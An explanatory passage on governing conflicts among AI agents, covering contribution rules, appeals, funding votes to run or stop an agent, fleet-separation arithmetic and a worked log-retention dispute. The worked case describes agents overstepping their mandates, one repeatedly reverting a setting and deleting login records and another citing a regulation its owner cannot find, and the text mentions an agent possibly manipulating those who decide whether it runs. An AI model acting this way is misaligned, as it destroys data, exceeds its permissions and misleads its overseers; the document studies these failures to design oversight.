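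Declared ownership, in which one agent controls a field, also carries over if the server rejects changes from other agents. If the agents belong to different companies, those companies must first agree on what the field means. One company may use "deadline" for the day a parcel leaves the warehouse and another for the day it arrives, so their agents could keep correcting each other's dates even though each date is right by its own company's definition. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing regularly whether agents still apply shared terms in the same way, and withdrawing certification from any term they disagree on too often.

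### Reviews and appeals

Projects that accept work from strangers' agents can't inspect every agent, but they can require evidence with each contribution. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, audited 50 software projects on GitHub and found none with a complete set of project-wide rules for such contributions. They designed a file that a project can publish with its code to specify which changes are risky, what tests or other evidence those changes need, and when a person must approve them.

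Fifteen people then reviewed contributions with and without material based on this file. They identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the material and 15 of 37 without it. So the material made the project's rules easier to apply, but the study didn't test whether it helped reviewers reject more bad changes or prevent conflicts between agents. In a separate check, 15 people used agents to prepare 45 contributions under the rules. All 45 gave the main information correctly, and 41 also met the strict format requirements.

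Appeals are simplest within a company, where both agents' owners usually have a manager in common. Between companies, Reid and colleagues suggest that contracts name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel important commitments. The process will still be much slower than the agents, so the contract should also state what happens to the disputed item in the meantime.

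People affected by an agent may want a say even if they don't own it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting them contribute to a fund for running the agent or a fund for stopping it. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who give 4 each contribute 20 in total and have a strength of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. One opponent who gives 36 has a strength of 6², or 36.

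The agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue, for example 40 to start and 10 to continue. This would prevent small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching it on and off, which the server signal did to Wikidata's bots. The proposal is a mathematical model for one agent whose harm people can reverse. Its main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who decide whether it runs.

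*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to gather opinions on more questions than people have time to discuss. In 1,000 simulated discussions, LLM agents represented invented people and wrote rules for swarms of agents. The rules included human approval for high-stakes actions, penalties for agents that caused harm, and protections like those for whistleblowers. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, so the experiment is poor evidence of how they would settle a real dispute.

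The same researchers had 746 people help decide how to divide AI safety budgets, but these people did not write rules for swarms. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves rather than have an agent represent them. In simulated budget discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Agents that represent people may be useful for suggesting rules, but the outcome of an appeal should not depend on whose agent writes the most.

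### A fleet of 200 agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents and wants to check every pair for conflicting mandates. There are 200 × 199 / 2, or 19,900, pairs. If a reviewer takes ten minutes on each, the work will take about 3,300 hours, or 83 40-hour weeks.

The company could instead divide the agents into 20 groups of ten and give each group access only to its own files and settings. Each group has 45 pairs, so the total falls to 900. One person could check those in 150 hours, or just under four weeks. A new agent would need checking against ten others instead of 200.

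The reduction is larger for loops among three agents. The full fleet has 1,313,400 possible groups of three, while the separated one has 2,400. Testing also becomes more practical, since thirty runs for every pair would take 597,000 runs in the full fleet and 27,000 in the separated one.

This works only if the groups are separate. Adding one security agent with access to all 20 groups would create 200 new pairs, and adding five would create 1,010, more than doubling the total. Agents can also affect each other without changing the same setting, as the two Kubernetes autoscalers did. The company therefore also has to separate shared budgets and measurements, or check the connections between groups.

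Clear mandates can reduce the work further. If each agent's entry lists what it reads, what it changes and the values it leaves behind, a program can find the overlaps within seconds, and people can concentrate on the pairs of agents that overlap. The list has to stay accurate, though, and a model shouldn't be its only check. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a single review by an LLM missed half the problems that arose as the code changed.

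### One conflict from approval to settlement

In one group of ten agents, a storage agent has a mandate to keep the company's log files for 30 days and then delete them to save money. A security agent has a mandate to keep login records available for investigations. Both can edit the setting that determines how long the company keeps its logs.

The registry flags the overlap before either agent starts work. Reviewers run the pair 30 times on a copy of the system. Each time, the security agent reports that 30 days may be too short but leaves the setting alone. The reviewers approve both agents and record the model version and the result.

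Some months later, the provider updates the model without notice. On its next weekly run, the security agent interprets the same instruction more broadly and changes the setting to 90 days. The storage agent changes it back to 30 that night. A week later, the security agent sets it to 90 again.

That night, the storage agent tries to undo the same change again. The software that controls the setting rejects the edit and reports the conflict to both owners. It also stops the agent from deleting login records directly, which would bypass the block. The agent can still delete temporary files and do its other work.

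The loop has lasted only a week, but the company has lost about seven days of login records, because changing the setting back to 90 can't restore deleted records. For changes that destroy data, the agent should have needed permission before the first undo.

The owners read the log and find that the security agent's behaviour changed after the model update. The agent says a regulation requires 90 days, but its owner can't find it and treats the explanation as unconfirmed. The owners still disagree about whether the longer period is worth the cost, so they ask the manager responsible for both agents to decide.

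The manager chooses 90 days for login records and 30 for everything else. An engineer splits the setting in two, so that the security agent owns the setting for login records and the storage agent owns the other. Reviewers update both mandates, repeat the joint trial with the new model and watch the log for two weeks, long enough for the slower agent to run twice. The storage agent's owner can appeal if the extra cost proves too high, but the 90-day setting stays in place during the appeal.

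If a hosting company owned the storage agent, the two organisations would have no manager in common. Their contract would need to name someone to settle the dispute, and require the hosting company to keep the disputed records until that person decided.
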